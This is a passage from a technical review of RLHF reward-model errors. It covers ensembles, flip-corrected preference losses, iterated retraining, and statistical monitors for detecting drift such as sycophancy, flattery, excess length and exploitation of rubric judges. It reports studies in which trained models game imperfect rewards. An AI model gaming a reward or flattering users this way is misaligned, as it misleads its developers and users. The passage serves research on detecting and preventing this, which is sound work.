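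Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the limit as an effective number of members, M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ), where M is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. They found that panels of four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This implies a correlation of 0.56, at which even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only 1.8. The true effective number may be higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like a mistake that all four models share.

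Reward-model ensembles work better when their members come from different pretraining runs. In *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), researchers at Google pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch at each of three sizes, then made five reward models from each copy. All 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. In best-of-64 summarisation with the largest size, responses chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time on average. Ensembles of five reward models from the same pretraining run reached 87.3%, and ensembles of five from different runs reached 90%.

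Even in the more diverse ensembles, the members shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue policy with one of these ensembles, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the data. Summaries doubled in length. All the members had extrapolated in the same direction beyond the responses that annotators saw.

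Disagreement within an ensemble can't reveal errors that all its members share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding any quantity to the true quality of each response and subtracting the same quantity from every member's error. The scores don't change, so nothing computed from them can distinguish true quality from shared error.

They also tested ensembles of five reward models on grade-school maths, using them to choose among a small language model's 32 attempts at each problem. At least one attempt was correct on 37% of the 120 test problems, but the attempt with the highest average score was correct on only 10%, which was 2.8 percentage points better than the average single member. The ensemble reduced the overstatement of scores more clearly than it improved the choices. None of the five alternatives to a plain average, which included taking the lowest score and penalising disagreement,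 chose significantly better.

### Penalising uncertain rewards

Independent, normally distributed errors with variance s² give a class of responses extra weight, which subtracting s²/(2β) from each score exactly cancels. A larger deduction steers the policy away from responses the reward model cannot score reliably, including good ones. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives adjusted rewards more generally by replacing the single score with a probability distribution over scores.

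In practice, the spread across an ensemble usually stands in for s², but this spread again leaves out error that the members share. Each member also takes memory and has to score every response. *RewardUQ* (2026) lists estimates that need fewer resources, such as a reward model that predicts its own variance. Rules that take the lowest or the median score need all the members to share a zero, which Bradley-Terry fitting doesn't provide.

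In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) flipped 25% of the labels from a 7-billion-parameter model that served as the true reward. They trained five small reward models on the same corrupted labels with different random seeds, then combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-N with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles raised the final true reward by up to about 75% over a single reward model, compared with about 30% when the labels were clean. With flipped labels, the true reward eventually declined when the scores were averaged, but not with the other two methods.

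In PPO, a single reward model needed a KL coefficient of 0.2 to prevent the decline, which greatly reduced performance. With either cautious rule, 0.01 was enough. Coste and colleagues conclude that cautious ensembles practically eliminate over-optimisation in best-of-N, while Eisenstein and colleagues are less optimistic. The labels may explain the difference. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which gives the ensemble members no common bias to learn, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences, which slightly favoured longer and more heavily copied summaries.

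Banerjee and colleagues used uncertainty to adjust the KL penalty instead of the score, multiplying the penalty on each response by the variance of its reward. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, 80 times with this method and 80 times with ordinary PPO, using the average of their ten reward models. The mean true reward did not differ significantly (0.34 with the method and 0.31 without it), but the variance between runs fell from 0.076 to 0.012, and the share of runs that ended below the reference policy fell from 29% to 5%.

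That is mainly a reduction in jitter. In their six other comparisons, the training reward was a random draw from an interval and the true reward was its midpoint, so there was no persistent error. The risk of ending below the reference policy fell from 36% to 7% in one of these comparisons, but only from 48% to 41% in another. A stronger overall penalty may also explain some of the benefit. Ordinary runs gave the penalty a weight of 1, whereas the ten reward models' variance averaged above 4 on benchmark responses.

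### Correcting the loss for flipped labels

If developers know the flip rate ε, they can change the loss so that the flips cancel on average. Let ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) be the usual loss for a pair, where m is the margin by which the model favours the recorded winner. The aim is a new loss L whose average over flips equals the loss on the clean label, whichever response truly won:

(1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m) = ℓ(m)
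(1 − ε)L(−m) + εL(m) = ℓ(−m)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, gives

L(m) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) introduced this loss for preference training. Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, it simplifies to ℓ(m) − mε/(1 − 2ε). The correction therefore adds a constant push towards the recorded winner. Flipped labels get that push too, but correct labels outnumber them, so on balance it restores the gaps that flips had shrunk.

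This correction increases variance. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that reaching a given accuracy takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as with clean labels, where ε is the flip rate. This matches the loss of information from flips described earlier. At a flip rate of 40%, it means 25 times as many comparisons. The cancellation holds only on average over random flips. A network that memorises individual pairs can lower this loss without limit by favouring every recorded winner more and more strongly, so repeated passes over the data are riskier than with ordinary DPO.

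They tested the corrected loss by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with 40% of the labels flipped. Training on clean labels gave a score of 0.99. With the flipped labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and the corrected loss scored 0.99. Label smoothing, an older remedy that adds the ℓ(−m) term instead of subtracting it, scored 0.83. In expectation, smoothing has the same effect as flipping the labels a second time. With a separate reward model and PPO, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94.

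If developers assume a flip rate of ε̂ when the actual rate is ε, the fitted probability's distance from one half is the true distance multiplied by (1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2ε̂). The table shows fitted gaps when ε is 20%.

| Assumed flip rate | Fitted gap, true gap of 1 | Fitted gap, true gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 1.30 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 30% | 1.71 | No limit |

Underestimating the flip rate leaves part of the shrinkage in place. Overestimating it exaggerates the gaps, and for clear pairs the best-fitting gap is infinite.

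The unbiased losses that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2026 are meant to remove this danger. Apart from a constant, their loss is the remedy mentioned earlier, which fits ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m) to the labels instead of σ(m). Their proof that overestimating the flip rate does no harm assumes that the better response would always win if nobody made mistakes. The correct gap is then infinite, so it can't be exaggerated. If the better response would sometimes lose even without mistakes, this loss has the same optimum as the loss from Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, and the table applies to both.

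The earlier correction and the 2026 loss differ in how they weight labels that the model strongly contradicts. At a flip rate of 20% and a margin of −4, such a label has a weight of 0.98 in ordinary DPO, 1.32 in the earlier correction and 0.05 in the 2026 loss. The low weight in the 2026 loss protects the model from flipped labels on clear pairs, but it would also slow the correction of a confident mistake.

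Wang and colleagues flipped a further 40% of the labels in two datasets and trained Llama-3.2-3B on them. For the win rates below, GPT-5 judged the trained models' responses against those of the model before preference training.

| Loss | Dialogue, no added flips | Dialogue, 40% added | Summaries, no added flips | Summaries, 40% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 85.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 56.1% |
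| 2024 correction | 88.0% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 77.3% |
| 2026 correction | 90.8% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 77.2% |

Using any correction provided most of the benefit. For separate reward models, the 2026 loss had a clearer advantage on summaries with 40% added flips. It won 77.5% of the time, compared with 68.6% for the earlier correction and 69.1% for the ordinary loss.

Neither correction works when labels are wrong in a consistent direction, and both can make the error worse. In the Sydney example, annotators chose agreement 62% of the time when they should have chosen it 38% of the time. A developer who mistook this for random flips at a rate of 20% and corrected for them would increase the reward model's gap in favour of agreement from 0.5 to 0.87. Wang and colleagues extend their theory to flip rates that vary between pairs, provided that each stays below one half, but they still assume that the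 better response would always win if annotators made no mistakes. In the Sydney example, the correcting response should have won only 62% of the time, so flipping 39% of the labels that favoured it, and none of the others, is enough to reverse the majority.

### The choices compared

The table assumes plain updates and a reward model that stays fixed during policy training.

| Choice | Jitter | Drift from persistent error | Cost |
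|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller step size α, same number of updates | Falls | Falls short of the same destination | Slower intended learning |
| More prompts per batch | Falls | Unchanged | More responses to generate and score |
| More responses per prompt | Falls until differences between prompts dominate | Unchanged | More responses to generate and score |
| Averaging weights late in a long run | Falls | Unchanged | Storage |
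| Larger β | Falls in proportion to 1/√β | Falls in proportion to 1/β | Intended change falls equally |
| Earlier stopping | Falls | Falls, most for rare responses | Unfinished intended learning |
| More comparisons | Unchanged | Chance part falls; shared bias remains | Annotation |
| Less biased labels | Unchanged | Shared bias falls | Expertise and checking |
| Averaging M reward models | Roughly unchanged | Independent part falls in proportion to 1/√M; shared part remains | M models to train and run |
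| Penalising uncertain rewards | Can fall | Falls where the reward models disagree | An uncertainty estimate; some good responses lose reward |
| Flip-corrected loss | Roughly unchanged | Removes shrinkage from random flips; can magnify one-sided errors | A good estimate of ε and more labels |

### Retraining the reward model during the run

A reward model that developers refit with new labels has parameters of its own, w, that change while the policy's parameters θ are changing. Two-timescale stochastic approximation studies such coupled procedures:

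w(n+1) = w(n) + γ(n)[g(w(n), θ(n)) + noise]
θ(n+1) = θ(n) + α(n)[h(θ(n), w(n)) + noise]

In the classical theory, both step sizes shrink and the ratio of the smaller to the larger tends to zero, so the faster process tracks the slower one. If γ is much larger than α, the policy barely moves while the reward model settles. The reward model therefore stays near the best fit for the current policy's responses, and the policy follows the mean field that this fit produces. If α is much larger than γ, the policy stays near the optimum for the current reward model, which changes slowly. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) describes earlier work that used two-timescale updates in nested problems of this kind.

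Preference fine-tuning is usually closer to the second case, since the policy may go through thousands of updates between refits. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) likewise treats RLHF as an outer problem over the reward's parameters and an inner problem over the policy's. In either case, training can settle at a point where the policy is optimal for the reward model and the reward model is the best fit to labels on that policy's responses, even if the reward model doesn't match the true reward.

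New labels help when the error is due to chance. Suppose developers collect four independent sets of labels, all the same size, and a reward model fitted to one set has a typical error of 1.

| Reward model | Typical error averaged over the four rounds | Typical error in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted once, then frozen | 1 | 1 |
| Refitted on the newest labels only | 0.50 | 1 |
| Refitted on all labels so far | 0.61 | 0.50 |

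The first column matters if one policy continues through all four rounds without settling. Refitting the reward model on new labels then turns a persistent error into something closer to noise that is redrawn four times during the run. If the policy settles in each round, or restarts from the reference policy, only the last reward model affects the final policy, and pooling the labels is better.

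New labels also cover responses that the first annotators never saw. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, identify limited coverage and a mismatch between the data and the target policy as basic problems of learning from a fixed dataset. If the policy flatters in 1% of its responses, only 2% of random pairs contain one flattering and one non-flattering response. If the reward model overrates flattery and training raises the rate to 40%, the share of such pairs rises to 48%, which gives annotators many chances to correct the error. But if flattery reaches 97% before the next refit, the share drops to 6%. A reward model fitted only to the current policy's responses is then trained on few of these comparisons, and its error can persist. Keeping older comparisons, or adding responses from the reference policy, preserves the contrast.

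A bias that annotators share recurs in every new set of labels. If the penalty always refers to the original model, refitting the reward model with the same bias produces the same shift from the original each time. The shifts add up if developers instead use each round's final policy as the reference for the next. With flattery overrated by 0.1 and β = 0.1, flattery would rise from 20% to 40%, 65%, 83% and 93% over four rounds. A single round with β = 0.025 would also end at 93%.

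Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared these options over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the answer pairs in place of annotators. The researchers then used a new 70-million-parameter reward model to train a small policy for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy was far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model each time still had a positive true reward at the same distance.

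Pooling all the labels and restarting each time gave the best results, as expected from the last column of the table above. Part of the advantage came from having four times as many labels by the end. Reward models trained on a constant number of labels, either the newest or a sample from all rounds, also did much better than in the first round, so the coverage from newer labels seems to help too. Most methods improved little after the third round, and all still showed some over-optimisation.

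Starting each round from the previous round's final policy was risky. When Wolf and colleagues did this with a constant number of sampled labels, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its mean true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Its responses had become less varied, so the later reward models had less information to learn from. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy worked better on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

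The simulated annotators in this experiment always applied the true reward, so every reward error came from limited data or a limited reward model. Real annotators who shared a bias would have repeated that bias in all four rounds, and the gap between the learned reward and their labels would have narrowed in the same way.

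## Which measurements during training can separate drift from jitter?

Wolf and colleagues built the true reward themselves, so they could compare every round with it. A developer watching a live run has only a series of measurements of some trait, and needs to know whether the latest rise will continue.

For GRPO, *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) splits the change in a response's probability into a systematic term and two noise terms, one from the choice of prompts and one from the rest of the batch. As in the general theory, the systematic term grows in proportion to the number of updates, while the noise grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. Measuring a trait adds sampling error, which doesn't accumulate.

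### What a trend in one run is worth

Take a trait that appears in 20% of responses, and suppose the developer samples 1,000 responses at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy). The sampling error of one reading is √(0.2 × 0.8/1,000), or 1.3 percentage points. If drift raises the trait by 0.1 point per checkpoint, two neighbouring readings can't reveal it, but a straight line through many readings might. With n evenly spaced checkpoints, the standard error of the line's slope is

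1.3 / √(n(n² − 1)/12)

After 20 checkpoints, a slope of 0.1 is about 2 standard errors from zero, and after 40 it is 5.8. Reusing the same prompts at every checkpoint also makes the slope easier to detect, because differences between prompts then cancel. If those differences account for half the variance of a reading, the slope after 20 checkpoints is 2.9 standard errors from zero instead of about 2.

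This calculation assumes that the policy moves smoothly and that all the scatter comes from sampling. But jitter also moves the policy, and each checkpoint starts from where the last one ended. If nothing pulls the trait back, it follows a random walk, which can easily look like a trend. If jitter has a standard deviation of 0.5 points per checkpoint, a line fitted to 20 checkpoints of a run with no drift has a typical slope of 0.12 points per checkpoint, which is more than the drift the developer is looking for.

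| Checkpoints | Slope of 0.1 in standard errors, sampling error only | Slope of 0.1 in standard errors, jitter included | Driftless runs that pass a two-standard-error test based on sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 46% |
| 40 | 5.8 | 1.1 | 70% |
| 100 | 23 | 1.8 | 87% |

More checkpoints make the false alarms in the last column more common, because the calculated error shrinks much faster than the actual error. Larger samples at each checkpoint would also make them more common. The developer therefore has to estimate training jitter separately.

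Published comparisons of models often leave out the variance between training runs. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes confidence intervals from 10,000 random resamplings of the evaluation tasks and notes that they don't capture this variance. Such intervals can show that two checkpoints differ, but the difference could still be jitter.

### How fast the changes grow

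One way to estimate jitter from a single run is to compare changes over short and long intervals. Let b be the drift per checkpoint, τ the jitter per checkpoint and σ the sampling error of a reading. The mean squared change over q checkpoints is then

b²q² + τ²q + 2σ²

With the numbers above, the three terms are 0.01, 0.25 and 3.2 at one checkpoint, and 16, 10 and 3.2 at forty. The drift term exceeds the jitter term after 25 checkpoints.

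A variance-ratio test summarises this in one number, the mean squared change over q checkpoints divided by q times the mean squared change over one. If the developer first subtracts the sampling part, a pure random walk gives a ratio of 1. With the drift in this example, the ratio is 1.3 at ten checkpoints and 2.5 at forty. The standard version of the test, which economists use on share prices, subtracts the average change first. This removes any constant drift, so the test detects only pushes that persist for a while and then change. A ratio below 1 suggests that something, such as the KL penalty, is undoing earlier movement.

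Sampling error makes drift and jitter hard to separate. If the developer doesn't subtract it, the standard ratio for a true random walk is about 0.17 at ten checkpoints, which looks like a strong pull holding the trait in place. Subtracting it means estimating a jitter variance of 0.25 as the difference between two numbers above 3, and 40 checkpoints are too few to do that precisely. Reducing sampling error's contribution to the size of the jitter variance would take about 12,800 responses per checkpoint.

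Even with perfect readings, one run contains very few long intervals. A run of 40 checkpoints has only one interval of length 40, and about one in nine runs without drift would reach a ratio of 2.5 by chance.

### Do successive updates agree?

A developer can also look at the parameter updates, which doesn't require sampling the trait. The statistician Georg Pflug proposed a diagnostic for procedures with a constant step size. It takes the inner product of each update with the next and keeps a running total. While the parameters are moving towards a resting point, successive updates tend to point the same way, so the products are positive on average. Near the resting point, a random push in one direction strengthens the pull back in the other, so the products become slightly negative on average.

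In the earlier example with a pull of strength one, a bias of 0.2 and α = 0.01, the average product is about +0.03 at the start and −0.005 once the parameter has settled. The individual products have a standard deviation of about 1, so distinguishing 0.03 from zero takes about 4,500 updates, and the parameter settles long before then.

The diagnostic can be more sensitive in large networks, because if many parameters drift, the expected inner product grows with their number d, while its noise grows only with √d. But a positive total then shows only that the policy as a whole is moving consistently, which it should be if it is learning anything, and not whether a particular trait is part of that movement. Optimisers with momentum, such as Adam, carry much of each update over into the next, so successive updates agree even when the gradients are pure noise. The test therefore has to use the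 raw gradients, from batches that share no responses.

Computing two gradients at the same parameters from separate sets of prompts avoids most of these problems. The part they share estimates the mean field, and the rest is noise. Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, made this kind of measurement while training Qwen3-0.6B on mathematics problems with GRPO and an automatic checker. At update 10, 11–22% of the reward gradient's squared length was reproducible across separate sets of problems. By update 20, this had fallen to 1.5–3.6%, while more responses were reaching the length limit.

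Drift can continue even when the reproducible share of each update is small. If 2.5% of each update's squared length is reproducible and keeps its direction from one update to the next, accumulated drift overtakes accumulated jitter after about 39 updates. At 15%, it takes about 6. In one of Lin and colleagues' runs, accuracy rose by 7.9 points between updates 20 and 100. With a learned reward model, the reproducible part would also include the model's persistent errors, since the same model scores both sets of responses.

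### An alarm with a known false-alarm rate

A developer who checks a trend after every checkpoint, and stops at the first significant one, will find one eventually in any run. Cumulative-sum alarms, which E. S. Page introduced for factory inspection in 1954, allow for this repeated looking. Let z be the latest reading's distance above its expected value, in standard errors. The alarm keeps a score

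S ← max(0, S + z − k)

and sounds when S exceeds a threshold. The allowance k makes the score fall back to zero when nothing is happening, and a persistent rise makes it climb.

With k = 0.5, a threshold of 5 and independent readings, a false alarm occurs about once in 930 checkpoints. If the alarm compares each reading with the starting level of 20%, a drift of 0.1 points per checkpoint triggers it after roughly 15 to 18 checkpoints. Watching fifty traits with independent alarms at this setting would produce a false alarm about every 19 checkpoints. Raising the threshold to about 9 reduces the combined rate to one in 1,000 checkpoints and delays detection by only a few checkpoints.

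These figures have the same flaw as the first slope calculation. After 40 checkpoints, jitter alone has typically moved the trait 3.2 points, and an alarm that compares readings with the starting level can't distinguish that from drift. Comparing each reading with a forecast based on the previous readings fixes this, because the forecast follows the random walk. The drift then appears as a persistent forecast error of only 0.2 standard deviations. An alarm tuned to that size, with k = 0.1 and one false alarm per 1,000 checkpoints, takes about 110 checkpoints on average to sound, by which time the trait has risen by 11 points.

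I would not expect any cleverer statistic to do much better on one run, since the drift must first outgrow the jitter.

Variance ratios, Pflug's diagnostic and cumulative sums are established statistics, but using them to track a trait during preference fine-tuning is a proposal. Of the measurements described so far, only the split gradients come from language-model training.

### Branching a run at half the step size

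Extra runs can provide evidence that a single run cannot. One option is to train twice from the same saved checkpoint, once with N updates at step size α and once with 2N updates at α/2. As calculated earlier, drift should be the same in both branches, while jitter should be 71% as large in the branch with smaller steps.

Suppose drift moves the trait by 4 points over the branch, and jitter has a standard deviation of 3.2 points at the full step size and 2.2 points at half the step size. One copy of each branch would be weak evidence, but with four copies of each, the averages would have standard errors of 1.6 and 1.1 points. A movement that remains at the smaller step size is probably drift.

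The averages can also differ. If the full-step copies rise by 4 points on average and the half-step copies by 3, extrapolating in a straight line to a step size of zero gives 2 points. The other 2 points of the full-step rise would come from effects that grow with the step size, such as the unequal changes in probability that fresh noise produces. The extrapolated value still includes both drift from a persistent reward error and the push from normalised advantages, so the branch test can't separate those two.

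The branches should share everything else, including the batch size and the optimiser's saved state. Number formats matter as well. Lin and colleagues' software stored weights at 32-bit precision but rounded them to 16 bits before generating responses. Changes smaller than half the gap between adjacent 16-bit values were lost in the rounding, though the 32-bit copy still accumulated them. In software that kept only 16-bit weights, halving the step size could erase part of the drift.

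### Repeating the run across seeds and reward models

A developer can separate drift from jitter by comparing ten runs that use the same reward model but different random seeds, as in the Sydney example. This comparison can't show how much of the drift came from chance errors in that reward model's labels. To measure that, the developer has to train several reward models on different sets of labels and run several seeds with each.

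Suppose we train with five reward models, using four seeds for each, and runs that share a reward model have a standard deviation of 3 points, or a variance of 9. Suppose also that the averages for the five reward models have a variance of 6.25. Each average covers four runs, so jitter contributes 9/4 = 2.25 of that variance. The remaining 4 comes from differences between the reward models, so drift has a standard deviation of 2 points across sets of labels.

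Drawing repeatedly from the existing comparisons, with replacement, produces new datasets without collecting new labels. This approximates the spread between datasets, but every resample contains the original dataset's chance errors, so averaging over the resamples doesn't remove them. The table shows the standard error, for 20 runs, of the estimated average drift across all the datasets that the same annotators might have produced.

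| Design | Standard error (points) | Separates label chance from jitter? |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, 20 seeds | 2.1 | No |
| Five reward models on resampled labels, four seeds each | 2.3 | Yes |
| Five reward models on newly collected labels, four seeds each | 1.1 | Yes |
| Twenty reward models on newly collected labels, one seed each | 0.8 | No |

The drift is known to within 0.7 points for the one reward model in the first row. The larger figure accounts for the risk that its labels were unrepresentative by chance. Five reward models are too few to measure the split precisely, and the estimate of 4 for their variance has a standard error of about 4.5. A developer who cares about the split should use more reward models and fewer seeds.

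None of these designs reveals a bias that all the annotators share, because it raises the average in every group equally, just as a desired change would.

This proposed design comes from the analysis of variance, and both of its parts have precedents. Banerjee and colleagues repeated training 80 times with one averaged reward model, and Bai and colleagues compared reward models fitted to separate halves of their labels.

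### The Price equation as a measuring instrument

A different approach reduces the sampling error in each measurement. The covariance identity used earlier to predict sycophancy in the final policy has a counterpart for any two successive checkpoints. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives this counterpart and recovers the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970.

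Let s(y) be a response's trait score and ω(y) its probability after the update divided by its probability before. The derivation is the same as for the final policy, with ω in place of exp(r/β)/Z, and it gives

change in the trait = Cov(ω, s)

with the covariance taken over the old policy's responses. If 20% of responses agree with the user and an update makes them 5% more probable on average, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and agreement rises to 21%.

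The formula needs a second term when training can change the score of a fixed response. This applies when the trait is an activation inside the network, because the same text can produce a different activation after training. The second term is the average of ω times the change in score. It is zero for a trait of the text itself, such as flattery, because whether a text flatters the user doesn't depend on which checkpoint wrote it.

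To use the equation, a developer samples responses from the old policy, scores them for the trait, and computes each one's probability under both policies. Two independent readings of 1,000 responses give a change with a standard error of 1.8 points, while the covariance from 1,000 responses has a standard error of about 0.06 points if ω varies between responses with a standard deviation of 0.05. This gain in precision disappears when the checkpoints are far apart, because a few responses with very large ratios then dominate the estimate.

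The covariance measures the movement that actually occurred, including jitter, so it eliminates sampling error but not the random walk. It can also be used to measure the jitter with little compute. From one checkpoint, the developer can try 50 alternative updates, each on a different batch, compute the covariance for each, and discard the updates. With plain gradient updates, the spread of these covariances gives the jitter per update to within about 10%. With Adam's usual settings, only a tenth of each new gradient enters the next update, so the developer would also have to account for its effect on later updates.

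Finding the drift this way is much slower. If there are 100 updates between checkpoints, the drift in the running example is 0.001 points per update and the jitter is 0.05. Averaging would require 10,000 alternative updates to put the mean two standard errors above zero, which is as many updates as ordinary training makes over 100 checkpoints.

### Hints and internal features

Soubki and colleagues tested their estimates on traits that the reward did not score. They call the rise or fall of such a trait hitchhiking. Their first language-model experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on multiple-choice arithmetic, where each prompt included another person's suggested answer. An automatic checker rewarded only correct answers. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90%, and added a condition without suggestions. They trained each condition for 100 updates with each of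 three seeds.

The sycophancy test used 512 questions, each with two different wrong suggestions, and measured how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the prompt suggested it. This effect ended near zero when the training prompts had no suggestions or had suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time. When the suggestions were right 50% of the time, the model learned to follow almost every wrong suggestion in one of three seeds. At each of 75% and 90%, it did so in two of three. The final Price estimates, averaged over seeds, were within 1.6 percentage points of the direct measurements.

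Averages across seeds can be misleading. At 75%, two runs followed nearly every wrong hint and the third did not, so their mean describes none of them. A likely explanation is that a model that can't yet do arithmetic gets more reward by copying a hint that is usually right, while one that learns arithmetic early doesn't need the hint. Chance would then determine which habit developed first, and consistent selection would reinforce it. A trend test on any one of these runs could correctly detect strong drift and still give a poor prediction for the next seed.

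In the second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 features inside Qwen3.5-2B-Base during 20 GRPO updates on grade-school maths problems. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activations as a large set of features, few of them active at once. They chose five features with the strongest positive correlation with reward before training, five with the strongest negative correlation, and five with almost none. They trained only the layers after the one they were measuring, so the score of a given text could not change and the equation's second term was zero.

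Features generally rose if their initial correlation was positive and fell if it was negative, with most of the movement happening within three to five updates. The uncorrelated features stayed near their starting levels overall, though some moved temporarily. Across three seeds, the Price estimates correlated at 0.98 with the measured changes from one update to the next.

Because the equation is an identity, close agreement shows that the sampling method works but does not test a theory of why traits change. Soubki and colleagues describe it as accounting rather than forecasting. Freezing the early layers is also impractical in most real training, and if they are not frozen, a developer would need to check repeatedly that a feature still represented the same thing.

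### Why the reward covariance can mislead

Lin and colleagues show that the covariance between the trait and the reward, which requires only scores and not probability ratios, can mispredict the direction in which the trait changes. With one prompt format, longer responses to the same problem earned slightly less reward on average, yet GRPO lengthened responses from 585 tokens to an average of 964 within 10 updates. With a prompt that asked for a direct answer in at most 32 tokens, the covariance was also negative, but responses shortened from 29 tokens to 8.

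This happens because a network can't adjust each response separately. An update moves shared parameters, and the policy is far more sensitive to some directions in parameter space than to others. Suppose one direction contributes +1 to the covariance between length and reward and another contributes −3, for a total of −2. If the policy is ten times as sensitive to the first direction, the actual change in length is proportional to 10 − 3 = +7. Lin and colleagues estimated these sensitivities before training, and the weighted sum correctly predicted whether length would rise or fall early in training in all three settings they tried.

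Their first update also shows why one step is poor evidence of drift. It caused a slight net shortening of responses, in a run that went on to produce much longer ones. A few sensitive directions lengthened responses, but the rest of the update outweighed them. Over the next 20 updates, the sensitive directions kept lengthening responses, while the other effects on length weren't consistent from one update to the next.

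### From measuring drift to predicting it

A forecast made before training gives a monitor something to compare the readings with. Reflection AI used one while developing Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, in a stage of training that combined automatic checks, rubrics and learned reward models. The forecast for a behaviour that appears in a fraction π of responses is

rate of change of the log-odds ≈ 2c · g · π(1 − π)

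where g is how far the behaviour's rewards lie above the alternatives, in standard deviations within a group, and c is a learning constant. Apart from constants, this is the drift formula for a noisy checker, with g in place of J/σ. The company measured π and g on a few dozen groups of responses before training and fitted c on one completed run.

A related equation for the reward itself predicted the gains of different reward components across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. A simpler prediction from the best reward the initial model could reach in several attempts had a correlation of 0.46. With the same constant, the behaviour equation also predicted whether specific misbehaviours would grow or shrink when the reward function changed. The developers used it to design filters and reward changes to counter unnecessary formatting and overused templates.

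This is the closest of these methods to routine use in preference fine-tuning. It cannot measure g for a behaviour too rare to appear in a few dozen groups. A correlation of 0.79 leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained, a mix of jitter and errors in the forecast.

The Price covariance and the forecast both combine all the reasons a behaviour became more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, aims to separate them. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and reports tests across several training pipelines and models. If monitoring shows which pressure produces a drift, a developer can try to remove the drift at its source.

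A trait's drift may also depend on how varied the training tasks are. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which reward-seeking (reasoning about how to obtain reward) could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks were diverse enough. Training reinforces a general strategy in every environment, but it reinforces a habit that works in only one environment just there. If the result holds for large models, a drift rate measured in a pilot run with little task variety could be much lower than the rate in the full run.

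## How can a monitor tell harmful drift from intended learning?

A forecast or trend test can show that a behaviour is changing, but not whether the change is wanted, because successful training also changes behaviour in a consistent direction. In the Sydney example, agreement rises under the faulty reward model and falls under the true reward. Both changes could pass a trend test, and the score used for training would rise in both cases. To tell them apart, a developer needs a reference that doesn't depend on that score.

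### Three outside references

The most direct test is to collect new human comparisons. Developers can sample pairs of responses from the current policy and check how often annotators prefer the one that the reward model scores higher. They can also have annotators compare the current policy's responses with those of an earlier checkpoint. If the average reward keeps rising after annotators have stopped preferring the newer responses, the policy is probably exploiting errors in the reward model.

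Tasks with known answers are easier to score. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes training Qwen3-1.7B on rewards from a language-model judge while logging whether each answer matched a key withheld from the judge. Over 100 updates, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. Responses also grew longer, which a trend test on length might have flagged, but the steady gap is good evidence that the policy wasn't exploiting the judge. The Sydney prompts have known answers too, so this kind of check can measure agreement with factual mistakes, though not excessive praise, which has no answer key.

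A second reward model or judge can score responses of any kind. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the same responses every 20 updates with the training judge and with a stronger judge from another model family. It treats a widening gap between their scores as a warning sign, on the grounds that a fixed bias in either judge shifts that judge's curve by a constant. This is true only if the bias adds the same amount to every score. Suppose the training judge overrates flattery by 1 point and the second judge overrates it by 0.6. If flattery rises from 20% to 40% of responses and nothing else changes, the average scores rise by 0.20 and 0.12. The gap correctly widens, but a developer who trusted the second judge would still conclude that 60% of the improvement was real. If both judges overrated flattery equally, the gap would not widen.

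Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of three leading models as the reference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong judge marking each response against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question. Every 25 updates, they measured the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

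| Training judge | Subject | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

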